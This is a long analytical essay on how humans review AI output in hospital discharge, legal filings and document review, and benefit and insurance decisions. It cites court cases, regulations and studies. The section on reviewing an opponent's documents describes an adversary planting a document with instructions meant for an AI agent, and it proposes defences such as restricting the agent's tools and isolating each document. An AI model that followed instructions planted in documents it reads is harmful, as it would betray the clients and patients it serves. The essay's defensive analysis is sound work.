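*Who's really in the loop?*, a June 2026 *Lancet* Viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues, argues that human review of medical AI works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as real protection (summarised in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026). Clinicians lack the time to question what the software produces and tend to defer to it, and a single reviewer may not see harms that fall on particular groups of patients. The Viewpoint recommends moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems.

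This is an argument rather than an experiment, and it claims more than the evidence supports. Doctors in Biro and colleagues' study caught a third of the faulty drafts, and human review of dictated notes removed most of the serious errors. But the argument does apply to a doctor who signs a summary of a patient she has never met.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes another pressure on reviewers. In its example, a specialist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but the software flags it as suspicious. Accepting the software's answer could lead to unnecessary treatment. To override it, the specialist must write a justification, and she is open to blame if the software is right. A discharge agent could create the same pressure if approving a prescription took one click and rejecting it required a paragraph. Hospitals can reduce this pressure by making a prescription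 as easy to reject as to approve and having a pharmacist follow up on the reason for a rejection.

In Duke Health's *Comment: Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen say that real oversight requires a reviewer who knows the system, has time to assess its output, and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. For trainee doctors, who often write discharge summaries, knowing the system may be the hardest of these conditions to meet. *From authoring to editing* observes that the published evidence on AI notes doesn't establish that reviewers are competent to find the errors, or even that they review the notes. The one doctor in Seoul who missed the invented splint was the least experienced, which is weak evidence for the same concern.

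### A wrong summary and a wrong prescription

The studies of discharge documents evaluated text written by AI tools, none of which placed orders. The studies' harm ratings therefore don't apply to an agent that prescribes.

An error in a discharge summary can harm the patient when the next reader acts on it. If the summary lists a discontinued blood thinner, the family doctor may remember that she stopped the drug in March, or she may assume that the hospital restarted it for a reason and renew the prescription. If the error is in a prescription, the patient can take the wrong drug the same evening. A pharmacist checks the order first, but she has little reason to call the ward about a normal dose of a common drug.

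An error in the discharge summary does harm more slowly than one in the prescription, but the harm may last longer because other clinicians will copy from the summary for years. Someone who knows the patient should read the summary carefully, and even a late correction helps. The prescription needs to be checked against a source the agent didn't write before the pharmacy hands over the medicine.

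### Who should check each step

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* finds that guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely specifies where to put it. The American Medical Association's *Principles for Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use* (2023) is more useful because it calls for specified points of human intervention in clinical decisions, and for doctors to apply their judgement earlier in the care plan as the potential for harm increases. At discharge, this favours a check during medicine reconciliation, well before the final signature.

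| Step | Who reviews | Against which source | Before which act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open outside records | A nurse or clerk | The patient's identity details | The agent reads the file |
| Reconcile the medicines | A pharmacist who has made her own list | The pharmacy's dispensing record and the patient's account | The agent proposes prescriptions |
| Place prescriptions | A doctor who may prescribe | The reconciled list, allergies and latest test results | The pharmacy dispenses the medicine |
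| Place referrals | The treating doctor | The hospital's notes and pending results | The patient goes home |
| Give instructions | A nurse, together with the patient | The approved prescriptions and appointments | The patient takes the first dose at home |
| Send the summary | The treating doctor for the content, a fixed rule for the address | The hospital's notes, results and approved prescriptions | The summary leaves the hospital |

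Outside records need only a quick check that they belong to the patient. A doctor should endorse an outside medication list only for comparison with other records.

**Medication reconciliation** should get the most expert time, even though everything in it is still reversible. The pharmacist makes her own list, from what the patient reports taking and what the pharmacy has dispensed, before she opens the agent's list. The software can then show her where the two differ. The discontinued blood thinner would appear only on the agent's list, so it would stand out. If she started from the agent's list, she would be looking for reasons to confirm eight entries that all seem reasonable.

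The dispensing record exposes the error whether it came from an injected instruction, an old list or the model itself. The record doesn't show medicines that the patient gets without a prescription or from another country, so the pharmacist depends on the patient's memory for those. Whether a hospital can afford a pharmacist's interview for every patient depends on how often its lists are wrong and how much harm the errors do. A hospital that can't afford it could start with patients who take blood thinners, insulin or many medicines.

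**Prescriptions** still need a doctor's approval after reconciliation, but she doesn't have to reconstruct the medication history, so she can concentrate on whether the dose suits the patient's current kidney function. She should see the pharmacist's open questions at the top, followed by what the patient took before admission, what the agent proposes to change, and why.

The most common referral errors are missing and invented referrals, judging by what Williams and colleagues found. A doctor can delete an invented rheumatology appointment fairly easily, since she knows whether anyone asked for one. A missing referral is harder to catch because nothing in the draft points to it, so she needs a prompt from elsewhere. Software can search the notes for phrases such as "follow up in clinic" and for test results that haven't arrived, and list any that have no matching referral. The search will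 miss some and raise false alarms, but it gives the doctor something to check. The referral should be in place before the patient leaves, although an insurer may still refuse to pay for care in a nursing home or rehabilitation clinic.

The patient can also review the discharge instructions, though workflow diagrams usually leave her out. If someone asks, she can say, for example, that her family doctor stopped the blood thinner. A nurse who goes through the leaflet with her, medicine by medicine, gives the hospital one more independent source before the first dose at home. This conversation doesn't replace the pharmacist's check, because many patients are too ill, tired or confused to review their medicines on the day they go home.

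**The summary** should go to the doctor who treated the patient, because she remembers the stay. The best time is after she has approved the prescriptions, because the software can then fill in the medication section from the approved orders and she doesn't have to check it for transcription errors. She can then concentrate on the diagnosis, the uncertainty around it and what the family doctor has to do. The Stanford doctors' comments support this focus, since the omissions they found included competing diagnoses and plans for stable chronic conditions.

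Under this arrangement, the doctor of a patient with eight prescriptions makes three decisions, on the prescriptions, the referrals and the summary, and a pharmacist conducts an interview. This may not be less work than today's discharge, but it moves the work to steps where an independent source is available and leaves the doctor with fewer lines that look correct but aren't.

Hospitals would also need to audit signed discharges, because a clinician can sign without checking the draft. Wang and Wang recommend suspending a tool after certain failures, such as a serious uncorrected error, an unauthorised disclosure or a bypassed review, even if its average results are good. They describe their scheme as untested, but the principle still suits discharge, because a patient can go home with the wrong drug even when most drafts are accurate.

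### The trial that is missing

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) studied residents at NYU Langone, who had ten minutes to read an unfamiliar patient's record and three minutes to edit a summary. According to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review, the hospital's next step is a randomised trial that turns the drafting tool on for some clinicians and off for others, and compares the quality of their notes and the time they spend. The trial would show whether drafts plus ordinary review produce better notes than doctors working alone, but not which review catches which error, or whether a pharmacist's review before the draft is more useful than a doctor's review after it.

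A trial of where to place human review would compare at least three arrangements. In the first, a doctor reviews only the finished discharge package. In the second, she reviews the same package with each line linked to its source. In the third, a pharmacist independently lists the patient's medications before the agent proposes anything, and the doctor reviews afterwards. The researchers would plant four kinds of error: an outdated medicine, an omitted allergy, an invented appointment and a line from an injected instruction.

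The planted errors have to be rare, because reviewers who see four faulty drafts in 18 may be more alert than they would be on an ordinary ward, which would make even Biro and colleagues' results too optimistic. If one draft in 20 contains an error, then by standard calculations the trial would need about 136 planted errors in each arm, or some 2,700 drafts, to distinguish a catch rate of one third from one of one half. A hospital that discharges 50 patients a day would need almost eight weeks per arm, and longer once the analysis allows for each doctor reviewing many drafts.

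Researchers could test planted prescriptions in a copy of the record system, using past patients' records, because it would be unethical to let one reach a pharmacy. For discharge summaries, they could plant errors in live drafts and have the software reveal and remove each one as soon as the doctor signs, before the document goes out.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) offers a way to score the results. Its experiment on correcting clinical AI measures whether the original error persists after the correction and whether a new problem has appeared. The physicians who judge each case don't know which arrangement produced it, and they can write down their own correction before they see the model's draft. A discharge trial should also count new problems, because a reviewer who deleted every unfamiliar medicine would have a high catch rate but send patients home without drugs they need.

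The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as an error. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined notes from three AI products that hospitals and clinics already use. Changing the checking instructions, while keeping the evidence and the checking model the same, raised the share of suspected errors that the model confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Planted errors mostly avoid this problem because they are already known, but it remains for errors the agent makes by itself.

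A trial of this size would measure errors in documents and orders, but it probably couldn't detect a difference in readmissions or deaths. Better paperwork doesn't guarantee fewer of either. Wang and Wang describe a randomised trial in which AI feedback raised hospitals' compliance with a sepsis treatment standard from 70.1% to 82.9%, with no detectable change in deaths within 30 days.

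## Legal practice: personal responsibility, sampling and recoverable mistakes

A hospital may never find out that a doctor signed a faulty discharge summary. A lawyer's mistakes are more likely to be discovered, because the opponent reads every filing and gains from errors in it. Lawyers also answer personally for what they sign, and courts have applied that duty to AI-written filings in hundreds of cases. Legal practice is therefore a good place to see whether personal liability makes people check a machine's work.

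### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every paper filed in a civil case. Anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies, among other things, that its legal arguments have a basis in law and that its factual claims have, or will probably have, evidence behind them. They certify this to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry (rule quoted in Richmond, 2025, *Rule 11 Signature Requirement*).

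Under an older version of the rule, quoted by Justia, the signer also had to certify having read the paper. The inquiry requirement is more useful, because a person can read an entire fluent draft without checking anything in it.

Lawyers must also supervise their assistants. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, require a supervising lawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that assistants act consistently with her professional duties. She is responsible for an assistant's misconduct if she orders or approves it, or if she learns of it in time to limit the harm and does nothing.

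The association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which is advisory, applies these duties to generative AI. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, quotes it as requiring managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI use, with the amount of checking dependent on "the GAI tool and the specific task". Under the opinion, lawyers should check the citations and analysis in court papers. A lawyer who uses a tool to summarize many long contracts may not have to read them all if she has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. This sampling is sensible for ordinary contracts, but less so for a contract written to mislead the tool.

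### *Mata v. Avianca*

A lawyer can sign a brief without checking its citations, as happened in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the case that made invented citations famous. According to Castel, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief for a New York federal court, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but opened none of the cited cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of the cases.

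Schwartz had searched for one of the cases, *Varghese*, and failed to find it, but he didn't believe that ChatGPT could invent a case. The risk of professional consequences for a false filing hadn't made him suspect that it could.

When the court demanded copies of the cases, the two lawyers supplied excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 in total. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and he wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem early.

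The false excerpts show why a reviewer needs a source that the model didn't write. Even an independent source can temporarily contain a fake case. Castel attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his ruling as an example, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, at first imported the opinion's full text. They removed it within days, but a lawyer who searched before then could have found what looked like a real case.

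### Counting invented citations

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, usually citations. It also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The list had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill. That is an average of five new entries a day, about the pace Charlotin described for December in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

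Vaquill's analysis of the American entries found 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. An entry may record only a warning. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, only 116 show a professional sanction, and 158 show a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. The largest sum was about $110,000, in an Oregon case.

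These figures can't show how often lawyers who use AI file invented citations, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. If American lawyers filed 100,000 AI-assisted papers in 2026, the 361 entries would represent about one in 280; if they filed five million, about one in 14,000.

The rise in entries also doesn't show that sanctions have failed. If the number of AI-assisted filings tripled while the share with unchecked citations halved, the number with unchecked citations would still rise by half, even though lawyers had become more careful. Courts may also have become better at spotting invented cases, or more willing to write about them.

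Many cases never reach the list. UNC Law Library points out that it includes only people who were caught and whose court reported the incident. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) adds that most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach Westlaw. Counts of the known cases also vary by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had flagged 889 and Westlaw 797.

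Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small firms may check less, but they also make up much of the profession. People without lawyers account for 59% of the American entries, while MBHB's *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem* puts their share of federal civil cases between 2000 and 2019 at 27%. Lawyers may be more careful because they can lose their licences, but they also have training and paid databases, and the 27% leaves out state courts.

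The list shows that hundreds of lawyers, at a minimum, were personally liable for a filing and still didn't make a check that usually takes a few minutes. It can't show how often liability leads lawyers to check, because those who check for fear of a sanction never appear on it.

### How the check fails

Some lawyers have left the checking to AI. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a brief didn't exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. He cited another invented case even after the court had warned him. In October 2026, the judge ordered him to pay $38,877.59, but she had already entered a default judgment against his client, who suffered more from the mistakes than he did.

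In a Louisiana case described in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk found invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. A workflow that required a new review whenever the text changed would have sent the new draft back to the clerk.

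A lawyer's name on a filing doesn't prove that the lawyer took part in preparing it. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes a lawyer who let others use his court login to file papers he hadn't written, reviewed or authorised. The court treated his Rule 11 duties as ones he couldn't delegate. An AI agent with a lawyer's login could create the same situation without anyone intending it.

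Time pressure also makes checking harder. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules but fined only two. The third, a local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors. Another court ordered a local lawyer to pay $14,000 for failing to meaningfully supervise colleagues from elsewhere, according to Reason's *AI in Court*. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a federal appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions. Lawyers therefore can't easily predict what penalty, if any, they will face for failing to check, which probably weakens the deterrent.

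Opposing counsel is useful as a second reviewer but can't be relied on to catch mistakes. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes *Dec v. Mullin*, in which a lawyer copied two non-existent cases from another brief and the other side didn't notice. The cases supported a legal standard that nobody disputed, so the opponent had little reason to look them up.

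Liability alone is therefore a poor substitute for a check built into the work. It gives a lawyer a reason to verify citations, but she may still be unaware that the tool invents cases, lack the time to look them up, or trust the output too readily because of automation bias. Citations are easier to check than most of what doctors and caseworkers review. Software can confirm that a case exists and contains the quoted words, but a lawyer still has to read it to decide whether it supports the argument.

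### Reading an opponent's documents

Lawyers also have long experience of reviewing more documents than anyone can read carefully. In American litigation, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The side that receives the request searches its files, holds back privileged documents, such as confidential legal advice, and hands over the rest, which may number in the hundreds of thousands. If the opponent uses an agent to read them, all the agent's material is untrusted and chosen by an adversary.

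Courts accepted software for finding relevant documents partly because people turned out to be bad at it. In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron tested a search through about 40,000 documents in a lawsuit over a train accident. The lawyers believed they had found at least three quarters of the relevant documents, but they had found about a fifth. In 2011, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared software-assisted review with human reviewers on five search tasks and reported that it found 77% of the relevant documents on average, against 59% for the human reviewers. Cormack had led one of the teams whose software they assessed, so the test wasn't independent.

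In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a case with about three million emails, Judge Andrew Peck became the first American judge to approve computer-assisted document review in a published opinion. Lawyers first mark a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant. The software uses these decisions to rank the rest, the lawyers correct some of its choices, and the cycle repeats until the ranking settles. The lawyers then discard the documents below a cut-off and read a random sample of them to estimate how many relevant ones the software missed. The protocol in Peck's case set this sample at 2,399 documents.

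By 2015, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, Judge Peck treated it as settled that courts would let a party use technology-assisted review. Courts require a reasonable search, not a perfect one, and both sides can use a sample to estimate how well the search worked and argue over whether that was good enough. Hospitals and benefit offices rarely have such an estimate for their reviewers.

### What a clean sample means

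Suppose lawyers read 1,500 randomly chosen documents from a discarded pile of 500,000 and find nothing relevant. If a share *p* of the pile is relevant, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*) to the power of 1,500. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.2%, so 0.2% is the 95% upper bound on the relevant share. A shortcut when the sample contains nothing relevant is to divide three by the sample size, which here gives 3/1,500, or 0.2%. In a pile of 500,000, that bound still allows for about 1,000 missed documents.

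| Documents sampled | Relevant ones found in the sample | 95% upper bound | Possible misses in 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0 | 0.20% | about 1,000 |
| 1,500 | 1 | 0.32% | about 1,600 |
| 1,500 | 3 | 0.52% | about 2,600 |
| 15,000 | 0 | 0.02% | about 100 |

The upper bound is a worst plausible case, and the true number of misses could be zero. Whether 1,000 misses would matter depends on how many relevant documents the review found. If it found 9,000, it caught at least 90% of the total, but if it found 1,000, it may have missed half.

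The calculation also assumes that the people reading the sample recognise every relevant document. If they recognise only two thirds, a clean sample of 1,500 gives no more assurance than a perfectly read sample of 1,000, and the number of relevant documents that could have been missed rises to about 1,500.

### The planted document

Random samples, like audits of finished cases, seldom catch a rare fault, and an adversary may need to plant only one document. If that document is among 500,000, a random sample of 1,500 has a 0.3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the lawyers would have to read 475,000 documents.

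Random selection makes it risky to plant many documents, because nobody can predict which ones people will read. If an opponent planted 100, there would be about a 26% chance that the sample included at least one. But the reader may still miss the instruction inside it, because she is checking for relevance, not looking for instructions to software. The usual sample also covers only the discarded pile, while an injected instruction can take effect as soon as the agent reads the document, whichever pile the document ends up in.

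The better protection is to limit what one document can do. An agent that sorts documents doesn't need to send messages or open web pages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a design in which a separate run of the model processes each document and returns only a restricted result. A planted document could then cause the model to sort it wrongly, but it couldn't affect the decision on any other document. Reviewers can spend some time on targeted checks, such as files whose displayed and extracted text differ suspiciously. They should report those results separately, because the 95% bound applies only to documents chosen at random.

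### Taking a document back

Lawyers reviewing large collections sometimes hand over privileged documents by mistake. Before 2008, some courts treated one such mistake as giving up the privilege, occasionally for every document on the same subject. Lawyers therefore had a strong reason to pay for several rounds of review.

Congress enacted Federal Rule of Evidence 502 that year to reduce this risk. A party that accidentally discloses a privileged document in a federal case keeps the privilege if it took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake and acted promptly to correct it. Once notified, the recipient must return, destroy or set aside the document and can't use it until the court settles any dispute. The recipient must also take reasonable steps to retrieve copies it has passed on.

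The court can go further and order that a party doesn't give up the privilege by disclosing material in the case. Such an order can protect the party without any argument about how careful the party was. It also binds other federal and state courts, while a private agreement between the two sides binds only them.

*Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe*, decided a few months before the rule took effect, shows what can happen without that protection. The defendants had dropped their plan for a clawback agreement. They used a keyword search to find privileged documents and handed over 165 of them by mistake. The judge ruled that they had lost any privilege in those documents, partly because they hadn't sampled the documents the search didn't flag to see whether it had worked. Even under the new rule, a party without a court order may need evidence such as sampling results to show that it took reasonable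 steps.

Clawback can correct a mistake only after somebody notices it. Even then, an opposing lawyer who has read a memo about the weakest argument in the sender's case will still know what it said after deleting it. The rule also protects only legal privilege and lawyers' preparatory work, so it doesn't make a patient's diagnosis or a trade secret private again.

AI agents add another difficulty, because if the recipient's agent has already read the memo, deleting the original may leave parts of it in a case summary, a timeline and a list of questions for witnesses. With provenance labels, the firm could find everything the agent had produced from the memo.

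### What agent workflows can borrow from law

**Verification against the source** is the method most worth copying. It catches an invented case whether the lawyer, a colleague or the model introduced it, as long as the source comes from outside the agent. Joe Patrice, a legal journalist quoted in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), worries that agents that do legal jobs from start to finish will hide the middle steps, where mistakes happen. An agent's draft should therefore link each citation to the official text, and the software should record whether the reviewer opened it. The record would show if a reviewer had signed without opening the cases, as LoDuca did, but not whether she had read them carefully.

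A **named signatory** is more useful if the signature refers to a particular check. UNC Law Library reports that Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 so that filings must include a statement verifying that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. It is too early to say whether this reduces errors, but a lawyer can't honestly sign such a statement after reading only for grammar. Similarly, a pharmacist could sign that she compared the medicines with the dispensing record, rather than that she "reviewed" the list. The agent shouldn't be able to use her login to sign for her.

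**Sampling** suits frequent, similar steps whose mistakes staff can still correct. A benefit office could check 1,500 of the dates and incomes its agent extracted before relying on the rest. If it found no errors, the error rate would probably be below 0.2%.

In litigation, lawyers can recover a document sent by mistake because the recipient has a legal duty to return it. A hospital could make similar arrangements with the practices that regularly receive its summaries, and briefly hold each outgoing message so that staff can cancel it. These measures would make some misdirected letters and wrong summaries less harmful, so the hospital could review letters and summaries more lightly. Prescriptions would still need to be checked before they are sent.

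## Benefit and insurance cases: when the law requires a person to decide

Someone refused a benefit may be ill, short of money and unsure of the rules, and so less able to catch a mistake than a litigant who has every reason to check an opponent's court filing for invented cases. Several legal systems therefore require a person to take part in benefit decisions. Error rates alone can't settle whether this requirement is right, because a person might still be needed in some cases that software would decide more accurately.

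### Why accuracy may not be enough

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York had to give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. A recipient had to be able to speak to the person deciding, challenge the evidence against her and receive reasons. The court thought written submissions unrealistic for most recipients. The same objection applies to an agent that reads documents, because it can read the file without error and still miss what the claimant would have said if asked.

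Discretion is harder to automate than calculation. Suppose a claimant misses a deadline because she took in a neighbour's children after a fire. Software can apply a list of accepted excuses, but somebody has to decide whether to accept a new one, and that decision will affect later claimants too. A public official has the authority to make that decision and is accountable for it.

However, human decisions are slow and uneven. A claimant who waits six weeks for a caseworker goes without the money in the meantime, even if she wins. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. Software that treated like cases alike would end that disparity. Where the law requires a person to decide, that person may also just sign the software's decision,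 and the claimant then waits longer without anyone hearing her case.

The disagreement depends on why the law requires a person to decide. More accurate software makes a caseworker unnecessary if she is there to catch errors, but not if she is there because the claimant deserves a hearing. A caseworker who signs without reading doesn't provide that hearing either.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court let the government stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. It weighed what the recipient stood to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what the safeguard would cost. Disability decisions relied mostly on doctors' written reports, and the court thought disability recipients were less likely to be destitute than welfare recipients. By the same reasoning, refusing emergency support calls for much more human attention than granting a claim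 in full, which leaves the claimant nothing to contest.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefit office would normally need the third exception.

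In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a loophole that the word "solely" seems to leave, in which software recommends a decision and a person signs it. The case is known as the SCHUFA ruling, after a German credit agency. A lender had refused the applicant, OQ, a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. On one reading, SCHUFA had only prepared a decision that the lender then made.

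The court held instead that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges noted that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases" and saw a risk that companies would otherwise circumvent Article 22. *Who is making the (automated) decisions*, by the law firm Bristows, adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

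That ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another. When the agent and the caseworker belong to the same benefit office, the question is whether the caseworker has a real part in the decision. Guidelines that European data-protection authorities endorsed in 2018 require someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The SCHUFA test concerns how heavily a decision depends on the score, regardless of the score's quality, so an office whose staff almost always followed an excellent score could still be making automated decisions.

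Claimants are also entitled to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court held that a person can demand a clear explanation of how an automated decision used her data, and that a complex formula isn't enough.

### The EU AI Act and the British test

Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns system design more than individual decisions. Companies that supply high-risk systems must build each one so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its outputs, and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. In private insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies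 but doesn't mention claims.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Even then, an office could comply with Article 14 without a person reading every refusal, because the article requires only that people be able to intervene. Article 22 already applies and gives an individual claimant more protection.

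Britain still defines solely automated decisions in law but has relaxed the ban on them. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains that the law used to prohibit these decisions with narrow exceptions and, since 5 February 2026, has generally permitted them with safeguards. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in evidence to Parliament that this removes an existing right for all decisions except those using special category data, which includes health information. A claim decided on income alone could therefore lose the stronger protection that a disability claim would keep.

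An office judging whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics. Britain's parallel rules for law enforcement, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), also apply this test when a decision is reconsidered, and they let ministers specify what counts as meaningful. Applying the test to reconsiderations would make sense for benefits too, since a claimant gains little from an appeal if the office runs the same model again.

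The details are still unsettled. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for the public sector written with the law firm Shoosmiths, calls for review that is timely, meaningful and competent. An office can measure timeliness from its existing logs, but to show that its reviewers are competent, it would have to know how many errors they catch.

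### Insurance denials in California and Arizona

American rules on medical insurance specify more precisely who must decide. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), an insurer's staff may approve a treatment, but only a licensed doctor, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. No tool the insurer uses may base its conclusion solely on data about a group. The law has been in force since January 2025, according to RACmonitor's *California Establishes Guardrails for AI in Healthcare*.

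In California, a written denial to the patient's doctor must also give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The insurer usually has five business days to complete the human review and decide once it has the necessary information, and at most 72 hours in urgent cases.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial of a claim or prior authorisation request individually before it is issued, if the denial is on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The law does not mention AI, although an earlier version of the bill explicitly banned AI denials. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) nevertheless presents the law as a ban on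 AI as the final decision-maker.

The final wording is better in one respect, because it also covers a director who copies a contractor's recommendation. But "solely" is as weak here as in Article 22, because a director who glanced at the diagnosis next to the software's recommendation could claim to have relied on both. Arizona doesn't require any record of what the director looked at, so a patient would find that claim hard to disprove.

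### The dispute over nH Predict

Neither state's law is likely to help many patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans older Americans can choose instead of the government's Medicare insurance, because federal standards override most state law for these plans. The best-known lawsuit over automated denials concerns Medicare Advantage.

nH Predict is a tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth. It compares a patient leaving hospital with similar past patients and estimates how much further care she will need. In November 2023, patients and families sued, alleging that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to refuse or end care. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealthcare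 paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

No court has decided whether the tool made coverage decisions. The plaintiffs allege that staff had to follow it under threat of dismissal, and that UnitedHealth issued new denials after successful appeals. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. A spokesperson for Optum, its health-services business, told Becker's that the tool helps inform providers and families about the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

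The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) let two of the seven claims against UnitedHealth continue. Judge John Tunheim had to treat the allegations as true because UnitedHealth had asked him to dismiss the case before any evidence was heard. Both surviving claims rely on UnitedHealth's insurance documents, which promised that its clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win by showing that people didn't decide, without proving that the tool was inaccurate.

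The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its purpose was to replace doctors' decisions, but not the tool's source code. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

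Other evidence fits the plaintiffs' account without proving it. A Senate subcommittee's majority staff investigated these insurers in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*, the report found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating the process. A new coverage policy or a different mix of patients could also explain the increase.

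Social media posts about the case often cite a "90% error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered traces this figure to the complaint, where it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It doesn't measure the error rate across all denials, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used much simpler software but did far more documented harm. To recover overpaid benefits, the government compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, the scheme divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight.

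Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and lived on benefits for the second half of the tax year. She reported everything correctly. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, so she appears not to have reported A$13,000 while on benefits, and the government sends her a debt notice. She then has to prove the notice wrong, perhaps with payslips from an employer that closed years ago.

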